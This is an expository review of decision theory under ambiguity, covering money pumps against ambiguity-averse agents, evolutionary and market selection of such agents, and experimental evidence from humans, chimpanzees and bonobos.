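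An agent with Ellsberg's preferences can't satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency here, however it updates. Before the draw, it prefers black to red but red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow, and the two choices differ only in whether yellow wins. If the ball isn't yellow, both become a choice between black and red. Consequentialism then requires the agent to choose the same colour in both cases, while dynamic consistency requires black in the first and red in the second. An EU maximiser avoids the conflict because a win on yellow adds the same amount to the value of both options, so it doesn't change which is better.

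### From changed plans to sure losses

A trader could exploit the agent's change of mind. Suppose a maxmin agent starts with the black-or-yellow ticket and pays the trader $2 to exchange it for the red-or-yellow ticket. The trader then reveals whether the ball is yellow and offers to reverse the exchange, with a $1 refund. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent now prefers black, so it accepts. If the ball is yellow, both tickets pay the same, so it accepts for the refund. Either way, the agent ends up with its original ticket and $1 less.

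An agent that predicts its own change of mind will not make the first exchange, but it can fall into a different trap. Suppose it starts with the red-or-yellow ticket. The trader will reveal whether the ball is yellow and then offer the black-or-yellow ticket plus $1 in exchange, unless the agent pays $1 to prevent this. The agent knows that it would accept the exchange whatever it learned, but it currently prefers the ticket it has. It therefore pays the dollar, although it could have kept its ticket for free by declining every offer.

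Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, prove that traps of both kinds exist for a very wide class of agents. To see how the proof works, consider a fair coin toss and a draw from an urn containing red and black balls in an unknown proportion. An ambiguity-averse agent would rather bet on heads than on red, and on tails than on black. Suppose the agent will learn only whether the results match, where heads matches red and tails matches black.

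- If they match, a bet on heads wins exactly when a bet on red does, and tails wins exactly when black does. The agent is indifferent within each pair.
- If they don't match, red wins exactly when tails does, and black wins exactly when heads does.
- Suppose that after a mismatch, the agent finds tails at least as good as heads. Red is then at least as good as heads too, so its preference for heads over red disappears whatever it learns.
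- Suppose it finds heads at least as good as tails. Black is then at least as good as tails, so its preference for tails over black disappears instead.

The proof doesn't depend on a particular theory of ambiguity. It assumes that the agent can rank all its options consistently and that, after learning something, it ignores the states its evidence has ruled out (consequentialism). It therefore applies to smooth-model agents, who have precise beliefs, as well as to maxmin agents. Both can lose out because they combine sensitivity to ambiguity with consequentialism.

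Selection would work against these agents only if someone exploited them, or if they passed up useful information to protect their plans. Otherwise, suppose each individual has an independently filled urn, and red and yellow are equally common on average. A ball that isn't yellow is then equally likely to be red or black, so abandoning the plan leaves the agents no worse off on average.

### Why selection favours keeping the plan

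Sadowski and Sarver (2026) argue in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences* that when a whole population shares the same urn, selection favours dynamic consistency at the expense of consequentialism. The plan with the highest long-run growth rate spreads fastest, and new information doesn't change which plan that is.

In each generation of a simplified version of their urn example, everyone's urn contains one black ball and either two red balls or two yellow balls, with equal probability. Each individual draws separately and learns privately whether its own ball is yellow. A winner leaves 2 offspring and a loser leaves 1.

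If there are two reds, a third of the individuals draw black, two thirds draw red, and nobody draws yellow. If there are two yellows, two thirds of the individuals learn that they have drawn yellow, and the rest have a black ball. The table shows how fast a type grows, depending on what its members bet on when their ball isn't yellow.

| Those who draw yellow | Those who don't draw yellow bet on | Growth with two reds | Growth with two yellows | Growth over one generation of each |
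|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Red | 5/3 | 5/3 | 2.78 |
| Win | Black | 4/3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Lose | Red | 5/3 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Lose | Black | 4/3 | 4/3 | 1.78 |

An individual who learns that its ball isn't yellow should therefore bet on red if yellow wins, and on black if yellow loses. Its own prospects are the same in both cases. By Bayes' rule, it puts the chance of two reds at 3/4, so its ball is red with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 and black with probability 1/2. But the best bet for its type also depends on how the others are doing. If yellow wins, many of them win when there are two yellows, so the type gains more from a bet that pays when there are two reds. If yellow loses, a bet on red would leave the type with no winners when there are two yellows.

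Sadowski and Sarver give a general formula for this. For each composition ω, let *μ*(ω) be its probability, *n*(ω) the share of the type who learn that their ball isn't yellow, *g*(ω) their average number of offspring, and *h*(ω) the average number for those who draw yellow. The growth rate is

Σ *μ*(ω) · ln[*n*(ω) · *g*(ω) + (1 − *n*(ω)) · *h*(ω)].

Because *h* is inside the logarithm, what happens to those who draw yellow affects which *g* is best for the others. A branch that one individual did not reach was still reached by others of its type. The same formula applies before and after individuals learn about their balls, so the plan that was best beforehand is still the best one to carry out.

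The argument depends on individuals receiving different signals. In the online supplement to a 2024 draft, Sadowski and Sarver also consider public signals, which everyone receives at once. Each public signal adds a separate term to the growth rate, so the best response to one signal doesn't depend on what the type would have done after another. Selection therefore doesn't favour violating consequentialism when signals are public.

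The favoured agent in this model again has a precise belief, which it updates by Bayes' rule. But a maxmin agent that makes a plan and keeps to it would choose the same bets in this example. If yellow wins, betting on red guarantees growth of 5/3, while black could bring as little as 4/3. If yellow loses, black guarantees 4/3, while red could bring as little as 1. A maxmin agent that updates and ignores the other branch bets on black in both cases, so it grows more slowly when yellow wins. As a result, the ratio of plan-keepers to these updaters doubles about every 34 generations.

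Experiments give the model mixed support. Sadowski and Sarver discuss an experiment by Dominiak and colleagues, who redrew the ball whenever it was the equivalent of yellow, so nobody was ever on the other branch. The model predicts no conflict between the principles in that design. In a study by Bleichrodt and colleagues that included both branches, 73.2 per cent of participants satisfied consequentialism and 66.2 per cent satisfied dynamic consistency, which is not what one would expect from the model. Sadowski and Sarver suspect that many people considered each question separately instead of adding up their possible winnings. *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2021) also finds that people deal with the conflict differently. It divides participants who depart from expected utility into those who keep to their plans, those who fail to foresee that they will change their minds, and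 those who foresee it and plan around it.

### Can a different set of probabilities avoid the conflict?

Epstein and Schneider (2003) proposed restricting which sets of probabilities an agent may have. Their condition, rectangularity, is explained in Hill's *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (2020). The set must contain every combination of a probability for what the agent might learn with a probability it might hold afterwards. A maxmin agent with such a set never wants to abandon its plan.

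In the urn, the chance of yellow ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of black if the ball isn't yellow ranges from 1/3 to 1. Combining every value of one with every value of the other gives black an overall chance of 1/9 to 1. The agent now prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow both before and after the news, because black-or-yellow wins at least a third of the time and red-or-yellow might never win. But it no longer acts on the fact that exactly a third of the balls are black, so it would refuse to pay $20 for a ticket that pays $100 on black, although the ticket is worth about $33 on average.

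This drawback is hard to avoid. To keep the chance of black at exactly 1/3 in every combination, the agent would have to settle on one chance of yellow. That would fix the probability of each colour, so the agent's belief would be precise. A set that is rectangular for one question may also not be rectangular for another, so the agent may need a different set if it learns whether the ball is red instead.

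Hill questions whether ambiguity-averse agents are inconsistent at all. In his example, an investor knows that a new drug has a 1/3 chance of regular performance, but doesn't know the chances of good and bad performance. Regular performance corresponds to the black ball, good to red and bad to yellow. The usual argument assumes that the investor expects to hear from the company only whether the performance is bad, but she may think that the company could also say nothing.

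If the company says nothing, she will still prefer a bet on good-or-bad to one on regular-or-bad. If it says that the performance isn't bad, her preference will reverse. In Hill's version, dynamic consistency requires her to prefer a bet now if she would prefer it in every situation she expects might arise. Her preferences differ between these two situations, so she can prefer either bet now without being inconsistent. Hill proves that if she knows she will hear only whether the performance is bad, dynamic consistency makes her set of probabilities rectangular, so she won't have Ellsberg's preferences.

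On this view, the agent in Elga and Gustafsson's proof, which knows exactly what it is about to learn, would not have the preferences that make it exploitable. Hill also argues that a consistent agent turns down free information only when accepting it would mean giving up other information the agent expected to receive.

This is a good defence of the investor's rationality, but it gives less reason to think such investors would survive selection. Fitness depends on what agents do when the news arrives, whatever news they expected. If members of a type think they might hear nothing, but in fact always learn whether their ball is yellow, they will still switch from red to black and grow more slowly when yellow wins.

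Other theorists give up less of one principle or the other. Bade (2022), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, allows only one inconsistency, which is that agents don't update their preferences when they learn the result of an independent randomisation. Their attitudes to ambiguity can still affect their behaviour, and information is nearly always valuable to them. Ellis, in *On Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Games*, proves that, in games where players have private information, those who satisfy both principles act as if they were EU maximisers with respect to what the others know.

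### Which imprecise agents are exposed?

The table compares maxmin agents that differ only in how they handle a sequence of choices.

| Maxmin agent | Elga's bets, known in advance | Trades with the urn tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Considers each choice separately | Gets nothing | Pays $1 and ends up with its original ticket |
| Predicts its later choices | Gets $5 | Pays $1 to avoid information |
| Makes a plan and keeps to it | Gets $5 | No sure loss |
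| Looks ahead, with a rectangular set | Gets $5 | No sure loss, but undervalues bets on black |

Distribution-regret minimisers take both of Elga's bets, but they can still face a sure loss with the urn. At first they act as if black and red were equally likely. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, they act on the midpoint of the new range for black, which is 2/3, whereas an EU maximiser who started with equal probabilities would update to 1/2. If the red-or-yellow ticket paid an extra $10 whenever the ball wasn't yellow, a regret minimiser that considered each trade separately would pay for the ticket and then trade it back, just as the maxmin agent did. So acting on a single probability at each moment isn't enough to avoid a sure loss.

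An imprecise agent is safest if it makes a plan and keeps to it. Elga doubts that this is rational, because an agent that cares only about money has no reason to keep a plan once breaking it looks more profitable. But if keeping plans increases fitness, the habit can spread whether or not anyone can justify it.

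## Do imitation and markets eliminate ambiguity-averse agents?

People can copy each other's habits within days, and a bad investment can ruin someone within a year. Imitation and markets could therefore remove ambiguity-averse agents much faster than births and deaths would, if ambiguity aversion makes them earn less.

### Copying people who did better

Schlag (1998), in *Why imitate, and if so, how?*, models individuals who repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs. Between choices, each sees what one other individual did and earned. Of all the simple rules that raise average payoffs whatever the odds, the best is to copy the other individual only if they earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings.

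Suppose black-market sellers deliver 60 per cent of the time. Paying in full then brings 20 or 0, an average of 12, while walking away always brings 13. If people copied anyone who did better than they did, paying would spread despite its lower average, because buyers who pay do better than those who walk away in 60 per cent of comparisons. Schlag's rule avoids this mistake by taking the size of the difference into account. A buyer who pays ends up 7 ahead of one who walks away if the seller delivers, and 13 behind if not. The pull towards paying is therefore 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 and the pull towards walking away is 0.4 × 13 = 5.2, so walking away spreads.

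The gap between 5.2 and 4.2 is the same as the gap between the average payoffs, 13 and 12. This is always the case, so in a large population an act's share changes by the formula

new share = old share + *k* · old share · (the act's average payoff − the population's average payoff),

where *k* measures how readily people switch. This is a form of the replicator dynamics. If half the buyers pay in full and *k* is 0.05, their share falls to 48.75 per cent after one round.

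The match with the replicator dynamics has limits. *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1994), an earlier version of Schlag's paper, says that it holds for large populations in the short run. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, by Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, shows that reproduction and proportional imitation can behave very differently when a population changes in discrete steps, even in games with two acts.

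### What imitators need to see

Imitation can do little to spread or eliminate a decision rule whose results arrive late or are hard to trace to it. The imitators in Schlag's model see payoffs immediately and know which act produced them. A black-market buyer's friends may know within days whether the goods arrived. But if a maxmin saver avoids shares for forty years, nobody will know until the end how much that cost, and by then the saver's salary, house and inheritance may have affected their wealth more.

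Sometimes people see only what others chose. *Sequential Learning under Informational Ambiguity* (Chen 2026) models maxmin individuals who choose one after another without knowing how good their predecessors' information was. If this ambiguity is great enough, they almost surely end up in an information cascade, following their predecessors and ignoring their own information. An act's popularity is then poor evidence that it works well.

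Imitation may also remove the advantage that caution has when a whole population shares the same luck. In a footnote, Sadowski and Sarver say only that they "suspect" their results could be extended to imitation, but under Schlag's rule this advantage disappears. Suppose a safe act pays 3, while a gamble pays everyone who takes it either 2 or 4, with equal probability. From any starting share, a good period raises the gamblers' share by exactly as much as a bad period would lower it. One act will eventually dominate by luck, and the gamble's chance of dominating equals its starting share. With reproduction, the safe act would almost surely win, as in the growth models.

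The same is true of bets on Ellsberg's urn when everyone has the same urn. Red and black have the same average payoff, so people who copy in this way will not come to prefer black. The advantage returns if an act's share grows in proportion to its payoff relative to the average, as in the standard replicator formula. Whether imitation rewards ambiguity aversion therefore depends on how people copy, which the theory doesn't settle.

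### How a market moves wealth

Investment returns multiply an investor's wealth much as reproduction multiplies a type's numbers, so long-run growth rates matter in markets too. *The Market Selection Hypothesis* (Beker 2023) describes the claim that trading gradually moves wealth to the investors whose beliefs are closest to the truth, and that prices come to reflect those beliefs. Economists had relied on versions of this idea since Alchian and Friedman, but Beker says nobody knew reasonably general conditions under which it holds until Sandroni's work in 2000 and Blume and Easley's *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* in 2006.

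Their result for EU investors requires three things:

- Markets are complete, which means that investors can buy or sell a claim on every outcome that matters to them.
- The total amount available to consume stays within fixed limits.
- Investors are equally patient.

Suppose a company's profits rise in 60 per cent of periods. One kind of ticket pays if profits rise, and another pays if they don't. Ann believes the true probability, 0.6, while Bob acts on 0.5. Both have logarithmic utility, so each divides the money set aside for tickets in proportion to the probabilities they act on. Ann puts 60 per cent of hers on a rise, and Bob puts 50 per cent of his.

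If profits rise, Ann's wealth relative to Bob's multiplies by 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. If they don't, it multiplies by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. On average, the logarithm of the ratio grows each period by

0.6 · ln 1.2 + 0.4 · ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020.

If Ann and Bob start equally rich, Ann will typically be about 24,000 times as rich as Bob after 500 periods. If the total payout is the same whether or not profits rise, the price of a ticket on a rise is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. The price starts at 0.55 and ends very close to 0.6.

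This takes a long time. After 100 periods, Bob still has about an 18 per cent chance of being the richer of the two, and if a period is a year, few investors live that long.

The market also rewards accuracy rather than precision. If Ann's probability were 0.7 instead of 0.6, she would slowly fall behind Bob, because 0.7 is slightly further from the truth than his probability is by relative entropy, the measure that matters here. Blume and Easley's result also covers investors who learn. Other things being equal, the market favours Bayesians who consider the truth possible, and among them, those who have fewer possibilities to learn about. If Bob began by considering every frequency equally likely and updated by Bayes' rule, Ann, with her original 0.6, would typically be only about 18 times as rich as him after 500 periods. Her lead would keep growing, but only with the square root of time.

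### When the better forecaster loses

Blume and Easley proved that beliefs and patience together determine which investors survive in complete markets. An investor survives if its consumption doesn't shrink towards zero. Suppose Ann saves 95 per cent of her wealth each period and Bob saves 98 per cent. Bob's extra saving adds ln(0.98 ÷ 0.95), or about 0.031, to the growth of his relative wealth each period, which is more than the 0.020 he loses through bad forecasts, so he takes over the market.

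Correct beliefs offer less protection in incomplete markets, where investors cannot trade claims on some outcomes. *Survival with Ambiguity* (Guerdjikova and Sciubba, 2012) summarises several results showing this. Coury and Sciubba showed that one can always construct an equilibrium in which an investor with incorrect beliefs survives. Beker and Chattopadhyay found cases in which an investor with correct beliefs vanishes, and others in which investors repeatedly take turns having almost nothing. In an economy that grows without limit, survival also depends on attitudes to risk.

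An EU investor's saving can also make up for its errors when all investors are equally patient. In *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, Borovička (2011) studied investors whose attitudes to risk are separate from their willingness to shift consumption over time. For plausible parameter values, two such investors with different beliefs may both survive, or either may come to dominate by chance. The market selection result is therefore fragile even without ambiguity.

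### The maxmin investor buys insurance

Suppose a maxmin investor thinks the chance of a rise in profits is between 0.5 and 0.7. If Ann is the only other investor and the total payout is the same whether or not profits rise, the price of a ticket on a rise is 0.6. The maxmin investor thinks a bet on either outcome could lose money, so it buys equal numbers of the two tickets and gets the same payout whatever happens. Its wealth keeps pace with Ann's, but it has no effect on the price.

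The investor would lose its wealth to Ann if its range ran from 0.4 to 0.55. At a price near 0.6, every probability in that range makes a bet on a rise look overpriced, so the investor would bet against a rise, just as an EU investor would who assigned a rise a probability of 0.55.

Condie (2008), in *Living with ambiguity*, proved general results about whether ambiguity-averse investors survive. As Beker (2016) summarises them in *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, a maxmin investor can survive against an expected-utility investor with correct beliefs only if the true probabilities lie strictly inside the maxmin investor's set of priors and the maxmin investor is fully insured. The maxmin investor therefore never affects prices in the long run.

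Full insurance is harder to get when the economy has aggregate risk, which is risk to the total that everyone shares. Condie proved that maxmin investors then almost surely vanish if their sets of probabilities include all those close to the truth. An example in da Silva's *Survival and Uncertainty through Variational Preferences* (2015) shows why. Good and bad years are equally likely, and there is more to consume in good years. One investor is an EU maximiser who knows the odds. The other uses maxmin with probabilities from 1/3 to 2/3, and both have logarithmic utility.

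Suppose total consumption is 1 in a bad year and 1.5 in a good one. Unless the maxmin investor is very rich, it buys insurance so that it consumes the same amount in both. The EU investor must then absorb the whole difference, and will do so only if the insurance costs more than its fair price. The maxmin investor pays as if bad years had a probability of at least 0.6. The ratio of its consumption to the EU investor's therefore rises by about 20 per cent in each bad year and falls by about 20 per cent in each good year. Over one of each, the ratio falls by 4 per cent. After 500 years, it will typically have fallen by a factor of about 27,000.

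Investors with a milder kind of caution can survive. In another of da Silva's examples, the investor considers every probability but penalises those further from the truth. If the penalty is large enough compared with the aggregate risk, the worst case after the penalty is the true probability. The investor then survives, but only because it invests exactly as an EU investor with correct beliefs would.

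Condie's theorem also requires a competitor who knows the truth. Suppose profits again rise 60 per cent of the time, and the only other investor is an EU maximiser who puts the probability of a rise at 0.4. A maxmin investor whose probabilities range from 0.5 to 0.7 will bet as if the probability were 0.5. That is closer to the truth than 0.4, so after 100 periods the maxmin investor will typically be more than 400 times as rich. The theorem shows that investors with accurate knowledge do better than cautious ones in these markets, but not that precise beliefs do better than imprecise ones when both investors have the same poor evidence.

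Guerdjikova and Sciubba similarly point out that Condie's EU investor knows the correct probabilities and the maxmin investor doesn't, so it isn't clear whether the maxmin investor fails because of ignorance or ambiguity aversion. Maxmin is also an extreme form of ambiguity aversion.

### Ambiguity aversion that makes investors save

In *Survival with ambiguity*, Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2015) therefore study a market where EU maximisers and investors who use the smooth ambiguity model have the same correct information. The economy can be in any of several regimes, each with its own probabilities for what people will earn. All the investors know the regimes and how likely each one is, so everyone has a precise belief. They can trade tickets that pay out depending on what people earn, but not on the regime, because nobody observes it directly.

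If the regime never changes, investors learn which one they are in. The ambiguity vanishes, and ambiguity-averse investors survive without affecting prices in the long run. They also survive without affecting prices if the regime changes every period but there is no aggregate risk, because everyone can then fully insure against changes in earnings, which also protects them from not knowing the regime.

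Ambiguity aversion matters only if the ambiguity is persistent and the economy has aggregate risk. An ambiguity-averse investor then behaves like an expected-utility maximiser with different beliefs and patience. Let *μ*(*n*) be the probability of regime *n* and *V*(*n*) the expected value of the investor's future in that regime. Let φ be the curved function of the smooth model, with slope φ′, and *C* a sure value that the investor considers as good as its actual prospects.

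1. The investor acts as if regime *n* had the probability *μ*(*n*) · φ′(*V*(*n*)) ÷ Σ *μ*(*m*) · φ′(*V*(*m*)), where the sum runs over all the regimes. The slope is steeper where the value is lower, so bad regimes get extra weight.
2. It acts as if its discount factor, the weight it gives to the next period, were multiplied by Σ *μ*(*n*) · φ′(*V*(*n*)) ÷ φ′(*C*). If this figure is above 1, the investor saves more.

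The ambiguity-averse investor puts extra weight on bad regimes and so bets badly, which lowers its wealth relative to an expected-utility maximiser with correct beliefs, but its extra saving raises its relative wealth.

Suppose there are two equally likely regimes. A good year has probability 3/4 in one and 1/4 in the other, and the investor's future is worth 22 after a good year and 6 after a bad one. Its expected value is then 18 in the better regime and 10 in the worse one. The last column of the table shows the gain from saving minus the damage from distorted beliefs. When this is positive, the investor gains on an equally patient EU maximiser with correct beliefs.

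| Function φ | Ambiguity aversion as prospects improve | Weight on the worse regime | Discount factor multiplied by | Net effect per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A straight line (EU) | None | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| ln *V* | Falls | 0.64 | 1.04 | +0.032 |
| −1 ÷ *V* | Falls | 0.76 | 1.08 | +0.042 |
| −e^(−0.1*V*) | Stays the same | 0.69 | 1 | −0.018 |
| 40*V* − *V*² | Rises | 0.83 | 0.83 | −0.243 |

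The table's second column refers to absolute ambiguity aversion, −φ″ ÷ φ′, which measures how much the investor dislikes a variation of fixed size. Investors whose aversion falls as their prospects improve have an extra reason to save, because the same ambiguity will bother them less when they are richer. This motive is strongest when they are poor, which is when they most need to save to survive.

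Guerdjikova and Sciubba's published article gives a condition under which saving always wins. The investor's absolute ambiguity aversion must fall as its prospects improve, and φ must satisfy

−φ‴ ÷ φ″ ≥ −2 · φ″ ÷ φ′.

The left-hand side, called prudence towards ambiguity, measures how strongly ambiguity makes the investor save. The condition requires it to be at least twice the investor's absolute ambiguity aversion. If the persistent ambiguity is large enough, investors who meet the condition almost surely survive. If there is also aggregate risk, they drive out the EU maximisers with correct beliefs and determine prices in the long run. Guerdjikova and Sciubba's 2012 version had shown only that a narrower group of ambiguity-averse investors survives with positive probability.

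The logarithm just meets the condition, since both sides equal 2 ÷ *V*. The function −1 ÷ *V* fails it, because the left-hand side is 3 ÷ *V* and the right-hand side is 4 ÷ *V*. This function still does well in the table, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. If the better regime almost always brought good years and the worse one bad years, and the two regimes were still worth about 18 and 10, an investor with this function would lose about 0.085 per period. So a strongly ambiguity-averse investor may save more than a mildly averse one and still lose out, because it bets so badly.

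Investors with constant or increasing absolute ambiguity aversion survive only if there is no aggregate risk. This helps to explain why maxmin investors do badly. Maxmin has constant absolute ambiguity aversion (Fabbri, Principi and Stanca 2024, *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes*), because adding the same amount to every outcome raises the worst case by exactly that amount. A maxmin investor's pessimism therefore distorts its bets without making the investor effectively more patient.

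Fabbri and colleagues also report an experiment by Baillon and Placido, in which absolute ambiguity aversion fell as prospects improved for about 40 per cent of the participants and stayed constant for another 40 per cent. Falling aversion, the attitude that can survive in Guerdjikova and Sciubba's model, is therefore common, but it does not satisfy their condition on its own.

Extra saving may also protect investors with false beliefs, in which case the market would no longer select for accuracy. According to Fabbri and colleagues, Beker and Chen (2023) show that any belief that rules nothing out can survive when absolute ambiguity aversion falls as prospects improve and uncertainty is high enough.

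Investors may still have to agree in their average beliefs. Araujo, da Silva and Faro (2016), in *Ambiguity aversion in the long run*, study smooth-model investors in complete markets where bankruptcy is allowed but penalised. They prove that the market has no equilibrium unless the investors' average beliefs become the same. For example, one investor might be sure that a company has a 0.6 chance of higher profits, while another considers 0.5 and 0.7 equally likely. These two can go on disagreeing about how ambiguous the company's prospects are, because both put the chance at 0.6 on average.

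Ambiguity-averse behaviour has a much better chance of surviving in these models than Condie's theorem suggests, but the investors who succeed with it have correct, precise beliefs. They beat EU maximisers by saving more, and a patient enough EU maximiser could save as much and bet better.

### Optimists and pessimists

In *Do Markets Prove Pessimists Right?*, Eichberger and Guerdjikova (2017) study investors with imprecise beliefs. Each generation lives for two periods and chooses between a safe bond and a risky asset. Investors use past prices and dividends to form a set of probabilities, which may stay wide however much data they have. Optimists put more weight on the best probabilities in the set and pessimists on the worst, while Bayesians have a single probability. Later generations imitate the types that earned more, and the shares of the three types follow the replicator dynamics.

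If investors remember all past data and a small amount of ambiguity persists, the Bayesians almost surely disappear eventually, even though they are right about the asset. Only pessimists remain, and they set the price.

The standard replicator formula suggests why. Suppose the bond always multiplies an investment by 1.1, while the asset multiplies it by 0.9 or 1.3 with equal probability. Both average 1.1, so the asset is fairly priced, and Eichberger and Guerdjikova's investors care only about averages. But everyone who holds the asset gets the same return in any given period. Over one good and one bad period, the bond multiplies wealth by 1.21 and the asset by 1.17, so pessimists who prefer the bond gain share.

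Once pessimists dominate, they push the price down, which raises the return for anyone who still buys the asset. If the price falls by 1 per cent, the asset multiplies wealth by about 1.19 over the two periods, still less than the bond. If it falls by 3 per cent, the figure is 1.24, and the wealth of investors who buy the asset grows faster than that of bondholders. This may be why the result requires the ambiguity to be small, since pessimists who perceive more ambiguity will demand a larger discount.

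The outcome also depends on how many past periods investors remember. If they remember only one period and there are no Bayesians, the market alternates between optimism and pessimism. High dividends increase the share of optimists, and low dividends increase the share of pessimists. If there are also Bayesians, they eventually set the price in every period. The average price is still below the asset's fundamental value, and the optimists and pessimists need not disappear.

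This is the clearest case of imprecise beliefs winning in a market, but the Bayesians are at a disadvantage because they are indifferent to risk and so accept shared risk without any extra return. An investor with correct beliefs and logarithmic utility would choose the portfolio with the highest long-run growth, and research on the evolution of investment rules has found that this strategy tends to take over. The model shows that pessimism can substitute for risk aversion when investors have none. It also relies on the ratio form of the replicator dynamics. If people copied each other by Schlag's rule instead, a fairly priced asset would on average neither gain nor lose share against the bond.

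### What ambiguity-averse investors earn

*Ambiguity Preferences and Portfolio Choices* (2019) matches administrative records of people's portfolios with their answers to a survey about ambiguity. The ambiguity-averse investors take more risk than the others, because they diversify less and favour their own country's shares, but they also earn higher returns on average. They rebalance more actively, tending to go against recent market trends, which keeps their exposure to risk fairly steady. The study concludes that the market for risky assets need not drive these investors out.

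Higher average returns are weak evidence of survival when they come with more risk. If returns average 6 per cent a year with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, wealth grows by about 4 per cent a year in the long run. With an average of 7 per cent and a standard deviation of 30 per cent, it grows by only about 2.5 per cent. How fast an investor's wealth grows also depends on how much they save, which returns do not measure.

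*Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) describes a study of household investment by Dimmock and colleagues, which found that ambiguity-averse people are less likely to own shares and put less of their money into them. They also own fewer foreign shares and more shares in the company they work for. Since shares have usually earned more than safer investments, people who own none will probably fall behind in wealth, even if the ambiguity-averse people who do invest earn good returns.

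Poor diversification can still help a group to survive. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) models investors whose funds close if they lose too much in one period. Rational investors all choose the same diversified portfolio because it gives each the best chance of avoiding such a loss. A single crash will therefore eventually close all their funds, while some investors with unusual portfolios survive it.

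Suppose all diversified funds hold the same portfolio, which has a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year, while each unusual portfolio has an independent 2 per cent chance. A diversified fund then has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, compared with 13 per cent for an unusual one. But the diversified funds fail together, so there is a 63 per cent chance that none will be left, whereas about 13 per cent of the unusual funds will almost certainly remain if there were many to begin with. Ambiguity-averse investors who each favour their own employer's shares would have some of this protection as a group if they work for many different employers. Investors in one country who all favour its stock market would not, because a national crash would hit them together.

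### Growing rich and living well

In complete markets, an investor can vanish even when the allocation is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no one could be made better off by their own standards without making someone else worse off. Blume and Easley's theorem covers exactly these allocations. An investor that saves 95 per cent of its wealth each period will fall ever further behind one with the same beliefs that saves 98 per cent. But if they start out equally rich, the one that saves less consumes two and a half times as much in the first period. It has no reason to regret the result, because it values the present more.

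It is harder to judge whether the market helps or harms investors with false beliefs, because the answer depends on whether we use their probabilities or the true ones. In the market for tickets on profits, Bob thinks trading with Ann raises his expected log wealth by about 0.005 in the first period, compared with keeping his wealth safe, but trading actually lowers it by about 0.015 under the true probabilities. The maxmin investor who pays too much for insurance knows that its wealth may shrink, but prefers that to a risk whose odds it doesn't trust.

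In Guerdjikova and Sciubba's model, the ambiguity-averse investors who take over do so by saving more, so they consume less in the early periods. Saving may also leave them less to spend on raising children.

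## Is ambiguity aversion in people and animals evidence of selection?

In the growth and market models, ambiguity-averse behaviour can spread under some conditions. Many people do avoid unknown odds, so selection may have given them the habit. The strength of the evidence for this depends on how common and how strong the habit is, whether other species share it, and what else could have produced it.

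### People and unknown odds

Dembo and colleagues compared two experiments in which people divided money among three assets. In one, people didn't know the odds for two of the assets. The other was identical except that people knew each asset had a 1/3 chance of paying. Overall, people's choices were about as close to expected-utility maximisation with the unknown odds as with the known ones.

Models with several probabilities still helped to explain the choices under unknown odds. Expected utility with a single probability distribution explained the choices of 28.6 per cent of people well, meaning that their inconsistencies amounted to wasting less than a tenth of their budget. The share rose to 50 per cent when Dembo and colleagues used whichever of two more flexible models fitted each person better, one with a range of probabilities and one with a fixed distribution. But the aversion was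 mild, as most people gave the worst case a weight only just above one half, and at exactly one half they would have acted as expected-utility maximisers.

Bland and Rosokha (2021), in *Learning Under Uncertainty with Multiple Priors*, studied how 84 students learned about the contents of urns. One urn held one, two or three black marbles out of four, and the students knew the probability of each number. Another urn had the same three possible compositions, but the students didn't know how the experimenters had chosen between them. Before any draws, after three and after six, each student chose between sure amounts and a bet that paid $33 or $5.

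Bland and Rosokha estimated that 60 per cent of the students learned by Bayes' rule from a single prior with both urns. Another 25 per cent did so when they knew the lottery, but used several priors when they didn't, as in Epstein and Schneider's model. These estimates depend on which priors Bland and Rosokha allowed in their analysis. When they allowed only priors over the three possible compositions, the multiple-priors model fitted better with both urns. But they found overwhelming support for a broader class of priors, which means that many students' beliefs did not match what the experimenters had told them about the urns.

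Neither experiment suggests that one way of handling unknown odds has taken over, but that doesn't rule out selection, which can preserve variety.

### Apes, monkeys and covered food

If other apes also avoid unknown odds, human culture cannot be the whole explanation. Rosati and Hare (2011), in *Chimpanzees and bonobos distinguish between risk and ambiguity*, tested for this in our two closest living relatives. According to Duke Today (2010), 16 chimpanzees and 14 bonobos chose between peanuts, which they liked fairly well, and a bowl that gave them either banana, which they preferred, or cucumber, which they liked less. In some trials the experimenter first showed them the possible outcomes, so they could see whether the chance of banana was 100, 50 or 0 per cent. In others, a lid stayed on the bowl. The covered bowl also gave banana half the time, but the apes chose it less often than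 the visible 50 per cent gamble. They did take it when the alternative was cucumber or nothing, so they weren't simply afraid of the lid.

Haux, Engelmann and colleagues (2023), in *Chimpanzee and Human Risk Preferences Show Key Similarities*, found a larger effect in 55 chimpanzees. A safe urn always contained one reward, and a second urn contained two rewards or none with equal probability. The chimpanzees chose the second urn in 55 per cent of trials when they knew the odds, and in 25 per cent when they didn't.

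It is hard to tell whether these animals disliked unknown odds or just an unfamiliar option. Haux and colleagues acknowledge that the chimpanzees may not have understood that only the odds were missing. If they doubted that an urn held any food, they had a different reason to avoid it. The cognitive science blog cogsci.nl reports that the apes in Rosati and Hare's experiment stopped avoiding the covered bowl by the second session. By then they were used to the lid, but they had also had a chance to learn how often they got banana from the bowl.

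To distinguish a dislike of unknown odds from a dislike of unfamiliar things, researchers could let apes get used to lids on bowls with known contents, and then give them covered bowls whose odds change from trial to trial. By then, only a dislike of unknown odds should remain.

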